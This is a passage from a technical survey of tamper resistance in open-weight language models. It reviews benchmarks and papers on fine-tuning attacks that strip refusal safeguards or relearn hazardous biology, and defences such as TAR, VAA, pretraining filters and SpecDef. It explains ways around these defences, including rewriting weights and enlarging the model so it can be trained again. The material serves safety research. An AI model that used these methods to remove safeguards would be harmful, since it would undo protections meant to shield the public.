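The attacker's model also remained usable. Rosati and colleagues tracked perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and treated a doubling as collapse. None of the attacks in the table doubled the model's perplexity.

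### Continuing the attack

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) kept the attack the same but ran it for longer. They argue that this favours the attacker, because the developer must choose a defence before release, while the attacker can decide afterwards how long to train.

A survey of fifteen defences, including MLAC, TAR and SEAM, found that each assumes a limited attacker. Some train the model to stay safe when its weights or activations change slightly. Others simulate a short attack, remove information from the model's current activations, or make harmful training reduce the model's general ability. Once the developer releases the weights, nothing maintains these properties, and enough further training can move the model outside the conditions the defence was built for. Specialists in image classifiers already check for a similar problem by doubling the number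 of attack steps and seeing whether the attack succeeds more often, since few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four models with seven or eight billion parameters, and attacked each protected model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. A separate model graded the answers to 1,000 harmful requests by how useful they were to the person asking, on a scale from 0 to 1. This harmfulness score was higher at the end of the attack than at release in all 72 runs. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520.

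Comparing protected models with unprotected ones is more informative than checking whether scores rose after release, which counts even the smallest increase as a failure of the defence. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six protected models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527 and the unprotected one finished at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference to the attacker's final model.

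General capability, measured as average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, did not always fall during the attack. The table shows three runs at the highest learning rate:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness, release | Harmfulness, end | Capability, release | Capability, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2-7B | 0.013 | 0.393 | 45.1% | 53.7% |
| CTRAP, Zephyr-7B | 0.028 | 0.521 | 57.4% | 50.1% |
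| VAA, Zephyr-7B | below 0.07 | below 0.07 | 42.5% | 37.8% |

Vaccine trains a model to keep refusing while its internal activations are slightly disturbed. The attack on it raised capability by 8.6 points, so the attacker ended up with a more capable model than honest users had received. CTRAP is meant to make the model collapse under harmful fine-tuning. Capability fell by 7.3 points, but the model still became very harmful.

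VAA trains a model to keep refusing after small changes to its weights, with extra emphasis on the examples it forgets most easily. It protected Zephyr, keeping harmfulness at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. But at release, the protected model's capability was 23.9 points below the unprotected Zephyr's 66.4%, a loss of more than half the unprotected model's margin over guessing. On Qwen3-8B, VAA protected the model differently, leaving the attacker with a moderately harmful model that could do little else. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while capability dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%.

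None of these runs was repeated, and all of them used the same harmful examples. The 600 questions used to measure capability were also used to help choose the settings for four of the defences. The attack was longer than usual, but VAA on Zephyr might have failed under an even longer one.

### Capability lost before any attack

*TamperBench* tests 21 models against nine kinds of tampering. For each pair of model and attack, it searches many settings for the one that produces the most harmful model, using the same kind of 0-to-1 score. An attacker can sometimes make a model comply with every request by damaging it so badly that its answers are worthless. The benchmark therefore counts an attack only if it lowers accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, by at most 10% of its earlier value. A model that scored 45% before the attack must still score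 at least 40.5% afterwards. Without this limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

The limit applies to the attack but not to the defence. If protection has already lowered a model's accuracy from 45% to 18%, the attacker only has to keep it above 16.2%. A low harmfulness score is therefore a good result only if the protected model was still useful before the attack.

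All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under their worst attack. The worst attack on a published TAR model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.12 lower than the worst attack on the unprotected version. However, before any attack, the TAR model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was about 18%, compared with about 45% for the unprotected version. Roughly 8 points of this 27-point loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. The loss is about twice the 12.6 points that Tamirisa and colleagues measured on MMLU. The two tests are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that protection damaged harder skills more than the original evaluation showed.

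Seven defences, each with its default settings, were then applied to three models. This table summarizes the results for average harmfulness after malicious attacks:

| Defence | MMLU-Pro before attack | Harmfulness after attack |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL and T-Vaccine, on the Llama models | 7–9%, down from 38–46% | 0.70 or more |
| TAR, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | not given here | 0.79, down from 0.85 |
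| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | not given here | within 0.04 of unprotected |

CTRL and T-Vaccine left the Llama models performing no better than guessing, and attackers could still make them comply with most harmful requests. TAR had no effect on the other two models. Default settings chosen for one model may not suit another, so part of these losses may come from reusing those settings rather than from the defences themselves.

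A further experiment, which tuned the settings of two defences on three models each, supports this explanation. The defences were Booster, which penalizes a model for learning from a simulated harmful step, and a version of TAR. In five of the six cases, the tuned defence reduced capability less than the default one. The capability loss from Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 14 points to 8, and the loss from the TAR version on Llama-3-8B fell from 13 to 7. Against a weakened attack, tuning also improved the protection, and Booster on Qwen3-8B lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every setting.

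### When a damaged model looks safe

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, combine safety and capability in a single score. They test a model at regular intervals during an attack, multiply the two measures each time, and add up the results over the whole attack:

$$\mathrm{TRI}=\int_0^T \mathrm{Safety}(t)\cdot\mathrm{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

Safety is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The length of the attack is scaled to 1, and a model scores high only if both measures stay high at the same time.

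TAR came last of eleven models with a score of 0.145, while an unprotected Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.316. TAR scored 0.917 for safety but only 0.144 for capability. A safety score of 0.917 means it answered only about 8% of the biosecurity questions correctly, whereas a model with no knowledge of biology would get a quarter right by guessing. TAR probably often failed to give a valid answer, in which case much of its measured safety resulted from its loss of capability.

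The harmfulness scores in *TamperBench* may have a similar bias because they depend on how specific and convincing an answer is. A model that complies but writes poor answers scores lower than a more capable model that also complies. Some of TAR's 0.12-point advantage might therefore reflect lost ability rather than resistance to tampering.

The combined score penalizes a defence for any loss of capability, even one that mainly hurts the attacker, so a model protected with SEAM would score low for collapsing as SEAM's designers intended. Small differences in the score also mean little. The best of the three protected Llama models beat the unprotected one by 0.005, but changing a single attack setting moved the unprotected model's score by 0.022.

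A defender can't rely on the collapse either, because attackers in Rosati and colleagues' relearning tests restored the knowledge in a TAR model without doubling its perplexity.

### What failed defences say about the trade-off

Stronger tests had a different effect on image classifiers. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 CIFAR-10 network by only 3 percentage points. Adversarial training had reduced the network's standard accuracy, but most of the robustness it added was real.

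Many of the language models lost capability but gained little real robustness. The Llama models with CTRL or T-Vaccine lost nearly all of their measured capability, and the modest reduction in their harmfulness may come from poorer answers. A developer would do better to release the unprotected model, or none at all.

These losses are also poor evidence that robustness has to reduce capability. If a defence fails, the loss shows that its training damaged the model, but a defence that worked might cause a larger or smaller loss. In the tuning experiment, for example, better settings removed almost half of the loss in two cases without reducing resistance to the full-strength attack.

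VAA on Zephyr is better evidence of a trade-off, because its protection lasted throughout the test and its capability loss was large. But this is one defence on one model, and another defence might protect as well with less capability loss.

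## 2025 to 2026: protection built in during pretraining

The defences in these comparisons all start from a finished language model, which already contains the knowledge the defender wants to block. A developer can also act earlier, during *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large collection of text. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues left text about dangerous biology out of that collection. Their filtered models did about as well on general tests as an unfiltered one, and withstood far more fine-tuning than models protected after pretraining. But in October 2026, an experiment on the same models raised doubts about how much of this resistance came from the missing text.

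### Why leaving text out might cost less

Methods such as TAR have to remove forbidden knowledge that the model has already learned. The weights that store this knowledge also help with harmless tasks, so changing them can make the model worse at those tasks, which is why TAR needs its retain loss. Filtering the pretraining data avoids this conflict. The model trains on the remaining text in the usual way, and it should lose only what the removed text would have taught it.

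O'Brien and colleagues also expected filtering to make attacks harder. Unlearning often leaves knowledge in a model, but if a subject was filtered out of the pretraining data, an attacker has to train the model on it.

Filtering also removes useful text, because text about dangerous biology teaches ordinary biology too, and any filter discards some harmless text by mistake. The developer has to decide what to remove before pretraining, the most expensive stage of training, so filtering can't protect a model that already exists.

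### The filter and general test scores

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* has two stages. The first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms and keeps any document that contains fewer than two of them. About 92% of the main collection passed this stage. In the second stage, a small language model trained on hazardous and harmless examples judges the rest. The keyword search takes little compute, but it is imprecise. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98% of the documents on the target subject, but more than half of the documents it flagged were about something else.

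O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion *tokens* (words or word fragments). The last 50 billion came from a separate collection with more scientific and instructional text. Their "strong" filter removed every document that the keyword stage flagged, about 8% of the main collection and 9% of the final one. The "weak" filter treated the main collection the same way but applied both stages to the final one, removing 5% of it. The team used some documents twice when training the filtered models, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

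| Filter | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The two biology columns use stricter versions of the WMDP questions. When models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did little or no better than guessing.

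The strong filter lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.7 points, or about 9% of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. TAR's biosecurity model had lost about 30%. The weak filter lowered MMLU by only 0.1 points. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Using both stages throughout removed less text than the weak filter, yet gave a lower MMLU score. The weak filter also raised the score by 7 points on a general test that asks for the last word of a passage, and it is hard to see how removing virology papers could have caused that.

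These models are much weaker than Llama-3-8B. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered model could answer half of the standard WMDP biology questions, so these scores might not reflect a loss of more advanced skills.

The filter added 0.83% to the training computation when both stages covered all the text, and 0.61% in the weak version. This is a small addition for a developer who already plans to train a model.

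### Fine-tuning and information in the prompt

The longest attacks on the filtered models lasted about 10,000 steps and used 305 million tokens of biology papers. Each took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best earlier defences did.

They also tested *circuit breaking*, which retrains a finished model to scramble its internal activations on forbidden text. Before any further training, this hid the knowledge about as well as filtering did, with a similarly small effect on general ability. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid it, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change.

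O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. Like Casper and colleagues, they think training data may be the greater obstacle. Creating the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000, and truly hazardous data may be even harder to produce.

A filtered model can still use hazardous information in the prompt. Researchers tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, which they wrote with the help of another language model. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary. The practical danger may be limited, because a person who can find the right passage can also read it without the model's help.

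Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. When other groups removed toxic text from the training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the reason is that models learn facts and behaviour differently. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training text, but a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request.

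### The same models with rewritten weights

In the earlier two-weight example, where the output is $wu$, two models gave identical outputs, but the one with $u=0.1$ learned far more slowly than the one with $u=1$. Anyone with access to the weights can turn the slow model into the fast one by multiplying $u$ by 10 and dividing $w$ by 10, which leaves the product unchanged. This is a *reparameterization*, a change to the weights that keeps a model's outputs the same but alters how the model learns.

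Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, rewrote the weights of two *Deep Ignorance* models, the unfiltered one and the one with the strong filter. The rewriting was very cheap and needed no extra training or data. They then fine-tuned each version on 1,173 WMDP biology questions and tested it on 100 others. The accuracies in this table are averages over three runs of 293 updates each, and the last column gives the median:

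| Model | Accuracy, training questions | Accuracy, new questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

With the original weights, the filtered model scored about 10 points lower than the unfiltered model on the training questions. Rewriting the filtered model's weights removed that gap. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights instead made it learn more slowly than the original filtered model, even though it had been trained on all the hazardous text. The slowed model is still not safe to release, because an attacker could reverse the change.

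Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once such rewriting is taken into account. They also prove that the amount of information about a forbidden subject in a released model cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. Elsewhere in the paper they say, more cautiously, that the result limits what filtering can guarantee but does not determine whether it is useful.

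The evidence better supports the cautious version. The attacks were far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original tests, and each was run only three times. Accuracy on the training questions can rise through memorization. On new questions, the rewritten filtered model was still 6 points behind the unfiltered one, though with only 100 questions, that gap could be chance. The full WMDP set also includes questions that a model can guess from the answer options, so some of the improvement may come from better guessing.

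The comparison also lacks an unfiltered model rewritten to learn faster. An attacker could speed up either model, so a fair test would compare the fastest version of each. The filtered model might still be slower. The experiment does show that the gap with the original weights doesn't reliably measure how much filtering hinders an attacker, because changing the weights can remove that gap with little compute.

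### Training against a subject during pretraining

Filtering ignores the discarded text, but a developer could also use it to train the model against the subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They first removed the most medical documents, up to 20% of all tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the loss on some of the removed text. In simplified form, this step is

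$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{med}}(\theta)$$

Here, $L_{\mathrm{med}}$ is the loss on medical text and $\eta$ is the current learning rate. The plus sign means that each step makes the model worse at predicting that text, and the suppression strength $c$ controls the size of each step. These steps increase pretraining computation by about 2% and memory use by about a third to a half.

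Tamirisa and colleagues found that raising the loss directly worked badly in TAR, so they maximized entropy instead. But when Glarou and Jaggi compared seven objectives, including maximum entropy, in their smallest model, raising the loss directly gave the best balance of resistance and general ability. They suggest that the ordinary training steps between suppression steps keep supporting useful predictions, so the suppression steps don't have to specify what the model should predict instead.

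To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed database, using the best learning rate they found for that model. They counted how many fine-tuning tokens it needed before it could predict new papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size could. General loss is relative to the unfiltered model, so a positive number means worse predictions of ordinary text.

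| Weights | Tokens to relearn, filtering only | Tokens to relearn, DETER | Ratio | General loss, filtering only | General loss, DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3.1 | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

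A loss increase of 0.04 means that the model gives the correct next token about 4% less probability on average, which is a small drop in general performance. For comparison, applying the unlearning method RMU to the largest filtered model after pretraining raised general loss by 0.06, and relearning took only 0.15 million tokens.

The damage was greater in biology, the subject closest to medicine. In the largest model, filtering alone lowered the typical probability of each token in a correct biology answer by about 36%, and DETER lowered it by about 45%. Most of DETER's loss therefore came from the filter, which removed far more text than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Averaging scores over many unrelated subjects could easily hide this loss.

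### Suppression strength and model size

Glarou and Jaggi also varied the suppression strength $c$ in the three smaller models. They tested four settings in each, with suppression starting after 60% of pretraining. At lower settings, raising $c$ made relearning much harder and increased general loss only a little. At higher settings, general loss kept rising, but relearning took hardly any longer. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar levelling-off in image classifiers as they put more weight on robustness.

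The trade-off improved with model size. Relearning took 3.7 times as many tokens as with filtering alone in the smallest model, 6.8 times in the next and 16.0 times in the 521-million-weight model. General loss was only 0.03 to 0.04 higher than in the unfiltered models. The highest resistance reached in any setting also rose with size. Larger image classifiers had likewise combined accuracy and robustness better, provided they had enough data.

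The start time affected which abilities suffered. In the 521-million-weight model, suppression from the beginning gave about 85% of the resistance of the late start and did less damage to biology performance. The smaller models lost more resistance by starting early. This may be because small models take longer to develop separate internal features for medicine, and raising the medical loss before then damages features they also need for other subjects.

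The ratios are large, but the amounts of fine-tuning are tiny. For the largest model, 2.09 million tokens is about 50 training steps, and the filtered model without suppression needed only two or three. These counts aren't directly comparable to the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* because the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and common vocabulary, without learning much medicine.

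The question tests support this explanation. When the filtered 521-million-weight model matched the unfiltered model on PubMed text, its loss on correct medical answers was still 1.54 higher, up from a gap of 1.37 before the attack. The DETER model's gap fell from 5.33 to 2.32. The token counts therefore measure how quickly a model learns to predict medical papers, and recovering usable knowledge may take much longer with either method.

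In longer attacks on the two largest models, DETER still damaged medical answers more than document filtering did, but by the end it was no better than a filter that removes individual medical words and phrases. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once and used weaker suppression for the largest one ($c=3$ instead of 5), so the comparison across sizes is not perfectly controlled. They did not test whether rewriting the weights would speed up relearning, as it did for the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model.

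### Kimi K3.1 Pro and cyberattack data

By October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot had removed hazardous training data from a model at the scale of the best commercial systems. The model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is open-weight and has about three trillion weights, roughly 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at attacking software as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training text and to security tasks in *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that rewards the model for completing tasks. It removed both kinds of data and kept the general coding tasks.

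The company then ran two versions of the model on an internal test that requires producing working attacks on recently disclosed weaknesses in real software. The version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the released version, trained without that data, solved 81.0%. Removing the data thus doubled the failure rate. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so removing the data prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

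Two differences from *Deep Ignorance* may explain why the effect was limited. Moonshot built the new model on the same base as Kimi K3 and removed data only from the later stages, so the model may already have learned a good deal about security. Attacking software also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A developer can remove papers on a particular virus without losing much else, but most of the knowledge a model needs to find a programming error also helps it fix the error.

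Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep an open-weight release from exceeding the strongest cyberattack ability already available. It says that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind commercial models that had been public for at least three months. The two scores describe the model before anyone fine-tunes it, and they don't measure whether the removal affected ordinary coding. An attacker who trained the released model on public security material might recover the missing 9.5 points quickly, since the model already has most of the necessary skill.

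## 2026: proved limits on slowing fine-tuning

Tests cannot rule out a faster attack, so a developer who wants a guarantee needs a certificate, a proved minimum for the attacker's effort. In 2026, Domenic Rosati of Dalhousie University and several co-authors examined whether the curvature of the loss or the amount of information left in the released model could provide one. They proved that an informed attacker can undo curvature-based protection by enlarging the model, and that removing information cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning.

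### Why high curvature forces small steps

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues treat tamper resistance as a matter of how many training steps an attacker needs. Curvature affects this number because it limits the learning rate. Suppose the loss depends on one weight $w$ and equals $\tfrac12 h(w-w_*)^2$, where $w_*$ is the best value and $h$ is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

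$$w_{t+1}-w_*=(1-\eta h)(w_t-w_*)$$

If $\eta h=1$, one step reaches the best value. If $\eta h$ is greater than 2, each step overshoots and lands farther from the best value, so training diverges. The learning rate therefore has to stay below $2/h$.

With a single weight, an attacker can simply choose a lower rate. High curvature slows training when the task also requires changing another weight whose curvature is low, because a rate small enough for the steep direction barely moves the weights in the shallow one. Suppose the shallow direction has curvature 1 and the attacker uses the rate $1/h$:

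| Curvature in the steep direction, $h$ | Learning rate | Steps to cut the shallow error to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 230 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | about 23,000 |

The ratio of the two curvatures is the condition number.

For more general losses, Rosati and colleagues use two standard results from optimization theory. Let $L$ be an upper limit on the curvature everywhere, and let $d$ be the distance from the released weights to the solution. The number of steps $k$ that guarantees success is

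$$k\ge\frac{L^2d^2}{g^2}\ \text{ (gradient descent)},\qquad k\ge\sqrt{\frac{2Ld^2}{\ell}}-1\ \text{ (Nesterov's method)}$$

Gradient descent succeeds when it reaches a point where the gradient is no larger than $g$. Nesterov's method, a faster variant that uses momentum, succeeds when it brings the loss within $\ell$ of its minimum. The result for Nesterov's method requires a convex (bowl-shaped) loss. If $L$ quadruples and $d$ stays the same, the number for gradient descent grows sixteenfold and the number for Nesterov's method doubles.

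The first result holds because a step at the rate $1/L$ lowers the loss by at least the squared gradient divided by $2L$. If the gradient stays above $g$ for $k$ steps, the loss falls by more than $kg^2/(2L)$. But it cannot fall by more than $\Delta$, the gap between the starting loss and the minimum, so the gradient must drop to $g$ within $2L\Delta/g^2$ steps. Replacing $\Delta$ with its largest possible value, $Ld^2/2$, gives the formula above. The version with $\Delta$ is more informative for a defence that leaves the model's outputs unchanged, because the starting loss then stays the same and the bound grows only in proportion to $L$.

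### Enough steps and necessary steps

Both formulas give a sufficient number of steps, but an attacker may need fewer. Nesterov's method is the best possible for the hardest losses in its class, but a particular language model's loss may be easier to minimize. The formulas therefore explain how curvature can slow training, but they do not guarantee a minimum number of steps for an attacker.

Nguyen and colleagues make this objection to an earlier argument based on condition numbers. In the example with curvatures 100 and 1, the usual bound guarantees only that the squared distance to the solution shrinks by 1% per step. But if the attacker's error lies entirely in the steep direction, one step at a learning rate of 0.01 removes all of it.

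A 2026 proof gives a lower bound on the loss that remains after a given number of fine-tuning steps. The bound is the initial gap, which shrinks slowly if the condition number is high, minus a sum of the squared gradients along the attacker's path. A defender therefore needs both a high condition number and small gradients on harmful data.

This bound is closer to a certificate, but the developer could not compute it before release because it depends on the gradients that the attacker will encounter later. The developer can shape these gradients reliably only near the released weights. The proof also assumes that the loss function curves upwards in every direction, which is not true of large neural networks.

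### How SpecDef raises curvature

Rosati and colleagues consider three ways to make fine-tuning slow. A defender could trap the attacker in a region where the loss is high but every small change to the weights makes it worse. Such traps are rare in deep networks, finding them is computationally intractable, and random noise during training can let the attacker escape. A defender could instead move the weights far from any harmful solution, but a pretrained model is already close to good solutions for many tasks, and earlier attempts to increase the distance failed. The remaining option is to change the curvature of the loss.

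Measuring curvature directly takes a lot of computation in a large model, so they proved a lower bound on it that depends on the weight matrices. The largest *singular value* of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. If this value is large in one layer, the loss must curve sharply somewhere, unless the neighbouring layers discard the stretched directions.

The SpecDef method multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a factor $\alpha$ and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. In most experiments, it changed 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. It requires no training, and changing ten layers of a model with 20 billion parameters took less than 15 seconds.

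The earlier two-weight example shows why $\alpha$ must be very large. The output is $wu$, the target is 1, and $w$ starts at 0. If the attacker trains only $w$, each step multiplies the error by $1-\eta u^2$. With $\eta=10^{-6}$, the outcome depends on $u$:

- With $u=1$, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 2.3 million steps.
- With $u=1{,}000$, one step removes the error completely.
- With $u=10{,}000$, each step makes the error 99 times as large and reverses its sign.

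Raising $u$ moderately helps the attacker, but raising it further makes training diverge. In exact arithmetic, the attacker could still succeed with $u=10{,}000$ by lowering the learning rate to $10^{-8}$. SpecDef relies on the fact that many language models learn nothing at rates below about $10^{-6}$, because the updates become too small to have any effect. If the highest stable rate is below that minimum, no learning rate works for the attacker.

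### Unchanged scores and failed fine-tuning

SpecDef changed Llama-3.1-8B's scores on WMDP, MMLU and three other standard tests by at most one point, whether $\alpha$ was 1,000, 100,000 or one billion. In theory, the added layers exactly cancel SpecDef's change to the model, so these differences probably come from rounding.

Rosati and colleagues then ran two attacks at five learning rates, with three runs each. One attack restored biology knowledge to a model that had already been through unlearning. The other trained a model to comply with harmful requests. A run stopped when its score passed 60% or when the model's perplexity doubled, which they counted as divergence. These are the average results at the lowest learning rate, $10^{-6}$:

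| $\alpha$ | Biology: steps | Biology: final accuracy | Biology: runs that diverged | Harmful requests: steps | Harmful requests: final score | Harmful requests: runs that diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no protection) | 120 | 61.6% | none | 293 | 61.9% | none |
| 1,000 | 176 | 42.4% | at least one | 33 | 67.4% | at least one |
| 10,000 | 13 | 20.4% | all | 13 | 61.7% | at least one |
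| 1 million | 10 | 21.6% | all | 10 | 4.3% | all |

With $\alpha$ at one million, every run of both attacks diverged at all five learning rates. The low step counts in the last row measure how soon the models collapsed, not how soon the attacks succeeded.

A smaller $\alpha$ could make an attack easier, as in the two-weight example. With $\alpha$ at 1,000, the model reached an average harmfulness score of 67.4% in 33 steps instead of the usual 293. On the 20-billion-parameter model, the same setting cut relearning from 580 steps to 16 at one learning rate. An $\alpha$ of 10,000 stopped the biology attack but not the attack on refusals, so a developer would have to test many kinds of harmful training before choosing $\alpha$.

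They also tried three training methods that adapt their steps to the curvature. The most successful, Muon, still reached 50% average accuracy on the biology questions with $\alpha$ at 10,000 and the lowest learning rate tested. With $\alpha$ at 100,000, all of its runs diverged. SpecDef also worked on an image generator, which did not relearn Van Gogh's style during 50 passes over the training images. Two earlier defences had failed within ten passes.

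### The loss of benign fine-tunability

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef "prevents training on all distributions", which includes harmless datasets. In the two-weight example, the factor $1-\eta u^2$ does not depend on the target, so training diverges whether an attacker trains toward an output of 1 or an honest user trains toward an output of 2. Training would also diverge for a hospital that tried to adapt a protected model to its own records.

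SpecDef therefore keeps the model's capabilities at release but gives up benign fine-tuning. TAR models lost much of their general knowledge at release but kept some ability to learn economics afterwards. Comparing only MMLU scores would suggest that SpecDef has almost no trade-off, even though fine-tuning is one of the main reasons to download an open-weight model.

SpecDef also increases the computation needed to run a model. It adds layers with their own weights, which anyone running the model has to store and process even though its answers stay the same. Applying SpecDef to every layer of a model with 360 million parameters increased its size to 876 million.

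Rosati and colleagues recommend this kind of protection for settings without a determined attacker. For example, it could stop a user from accidentally removing a safeguard, or stop automated training from rewarding unsafe behaviour. These uses suit models that nobody needs to retrain.

### A cost that grows in proportion to model size

Against an attacker who understands the defence, Rosati and colleagues proved that any method of this kind has a limited effect. They consider changes that preserve a model's outputs but can raise its curvature without limit. Such changes must act through the weight matrices if three conditions hold:

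- The model is a feed-forward network, in which information passes through the layers in order.
- Its inputs have a limited size.
- Its activation functions neither stretch their inputs much nor bend sharply.

They extend the result to transformers and other common architectures under further technical assumptions.

Let $M$ be the largest singular value in any weight matrix. The limit theorem shows that an attacker can reduce $M$ to

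$$M^{1/k}$$

by making the model about $k$ times as large, without changing its outputs. If $M$ is one million, doubling the size reduces it to 1,000, tripling reduces it to 100, and a sixfold increase reduces it to 10. Lower singular values reduce the curvature, which lets the attacker use a normal learning rate again.

The defender can make $M$ a thousand times larger by choosing a larger $\alpha$, but the $k$ that the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of $M$. To bring the largest singular value down to 100, an attacker needs $k=3$ when $M$ is one million and $k=4.5$ when $M$ is one billion.

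An experiment on a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B agrees with this calculation. With that layer protected, the attack failed at first for every $\alpha$ tested. It worked again at $k=2$ for $\alpha=10^5$, at $k=3$ for $\alpha=10^6$ and at $k=4$ for $\alpha=10^9$. Taking $\alpha$ as $M$, the attack succeeded whenever $M^{1/k}$ was about 316 or less and failed whenever it was 1,000 or more. With the smallest $k$ that worked, the attack took 30 to 130 steps, compared with 80 for the unprotected model.

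### The measured cost on a small model

Protecting every layer makes the attack take more computation, because moderate stretching in each layer multiplies through the network. For example, doubling the signal in each of 20 layers makes it about a million times as large. Rosati and colleagues measured this increase in computation on SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small chat model with a safeguard that makes it return nothing when given a harmful request. Without SpecDef, ten steps of fine-tuning removed the safeguard.

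They applied SpecDef to all layers and then measured how much larger the attacker had to make the model:

| $\alpha$ | Increase needed to restore training |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 4 times |
| 1 million | about 6 times |
| 10 million | about 10 times |

These factors are relative to the 876-million-parameter model that SpecDef had already enlarged, and they exclude some parts of the model, such as the output layer. For the largest $\alpha$, the whole model grew to 4.99 billion parameters, 5.7 times its protected size. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

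An attacker could still run this on a single ordinary graphics card. The same relative increase would matter more for a large model. A 5.7-fold increase would bring a protected model with 70 billion parameters to about 400 billion, which few individuals could train. Rosati and colleagues expect such costs to deter attackers with little skill or money, but not a state that wants to develop weapons.

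Defeating SpecDef could also take less effort than these figures suggest. SpecDef does not hide its added layers, and Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could undo the change directly. The theorem also covers more carefully disguised versions, so hiding the change would not remove the limit.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits how much security a defender can gain from curvature, but it does not prove that a secure model must be less useful. SpecDef prevents harmless training because it raises curvature for every dataset, which the theorem does not require. A method that slowed only harmful training could keep the model fully useful to honest users and still be vulnerable to the same attack.

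The paper's broader conclusion is less certain than its theorem. Rosati and colleagues write that the attack applies to any open-weight safety method that works by maximizing training time on unsafe tasks. This is true only if such methods cannot slow training by creating traps or by increasing the distance from the harmful solution. Their case against these two alternatives relies on earlier experiments and on results about how hard traps are to find, which make it unlikely that either would work but do not prove it impossible for every network.

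The theorem also assumes an attacker who can change the architecture and knows how. It does not cover a service that lets customers fine-tune a model without access to its weights, since the provider can refuse to enlarge the model. For open-weight models, Rosati and colleagues suggest looking beyond training speed to ordinary computer security, such as hardware that runs only approved software.

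### Zero information and recovery in one step

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), Rosati and colleagues tested whether a defender can guarantee that fine-tuning will be slow by removing all information about the harmful task from the model. They measured information by *mutual information*, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict another.

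Their counterexample has a single parameter. The input $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the correct label $Y$ is equal to $X$. The model computes

$$Z=aX$$

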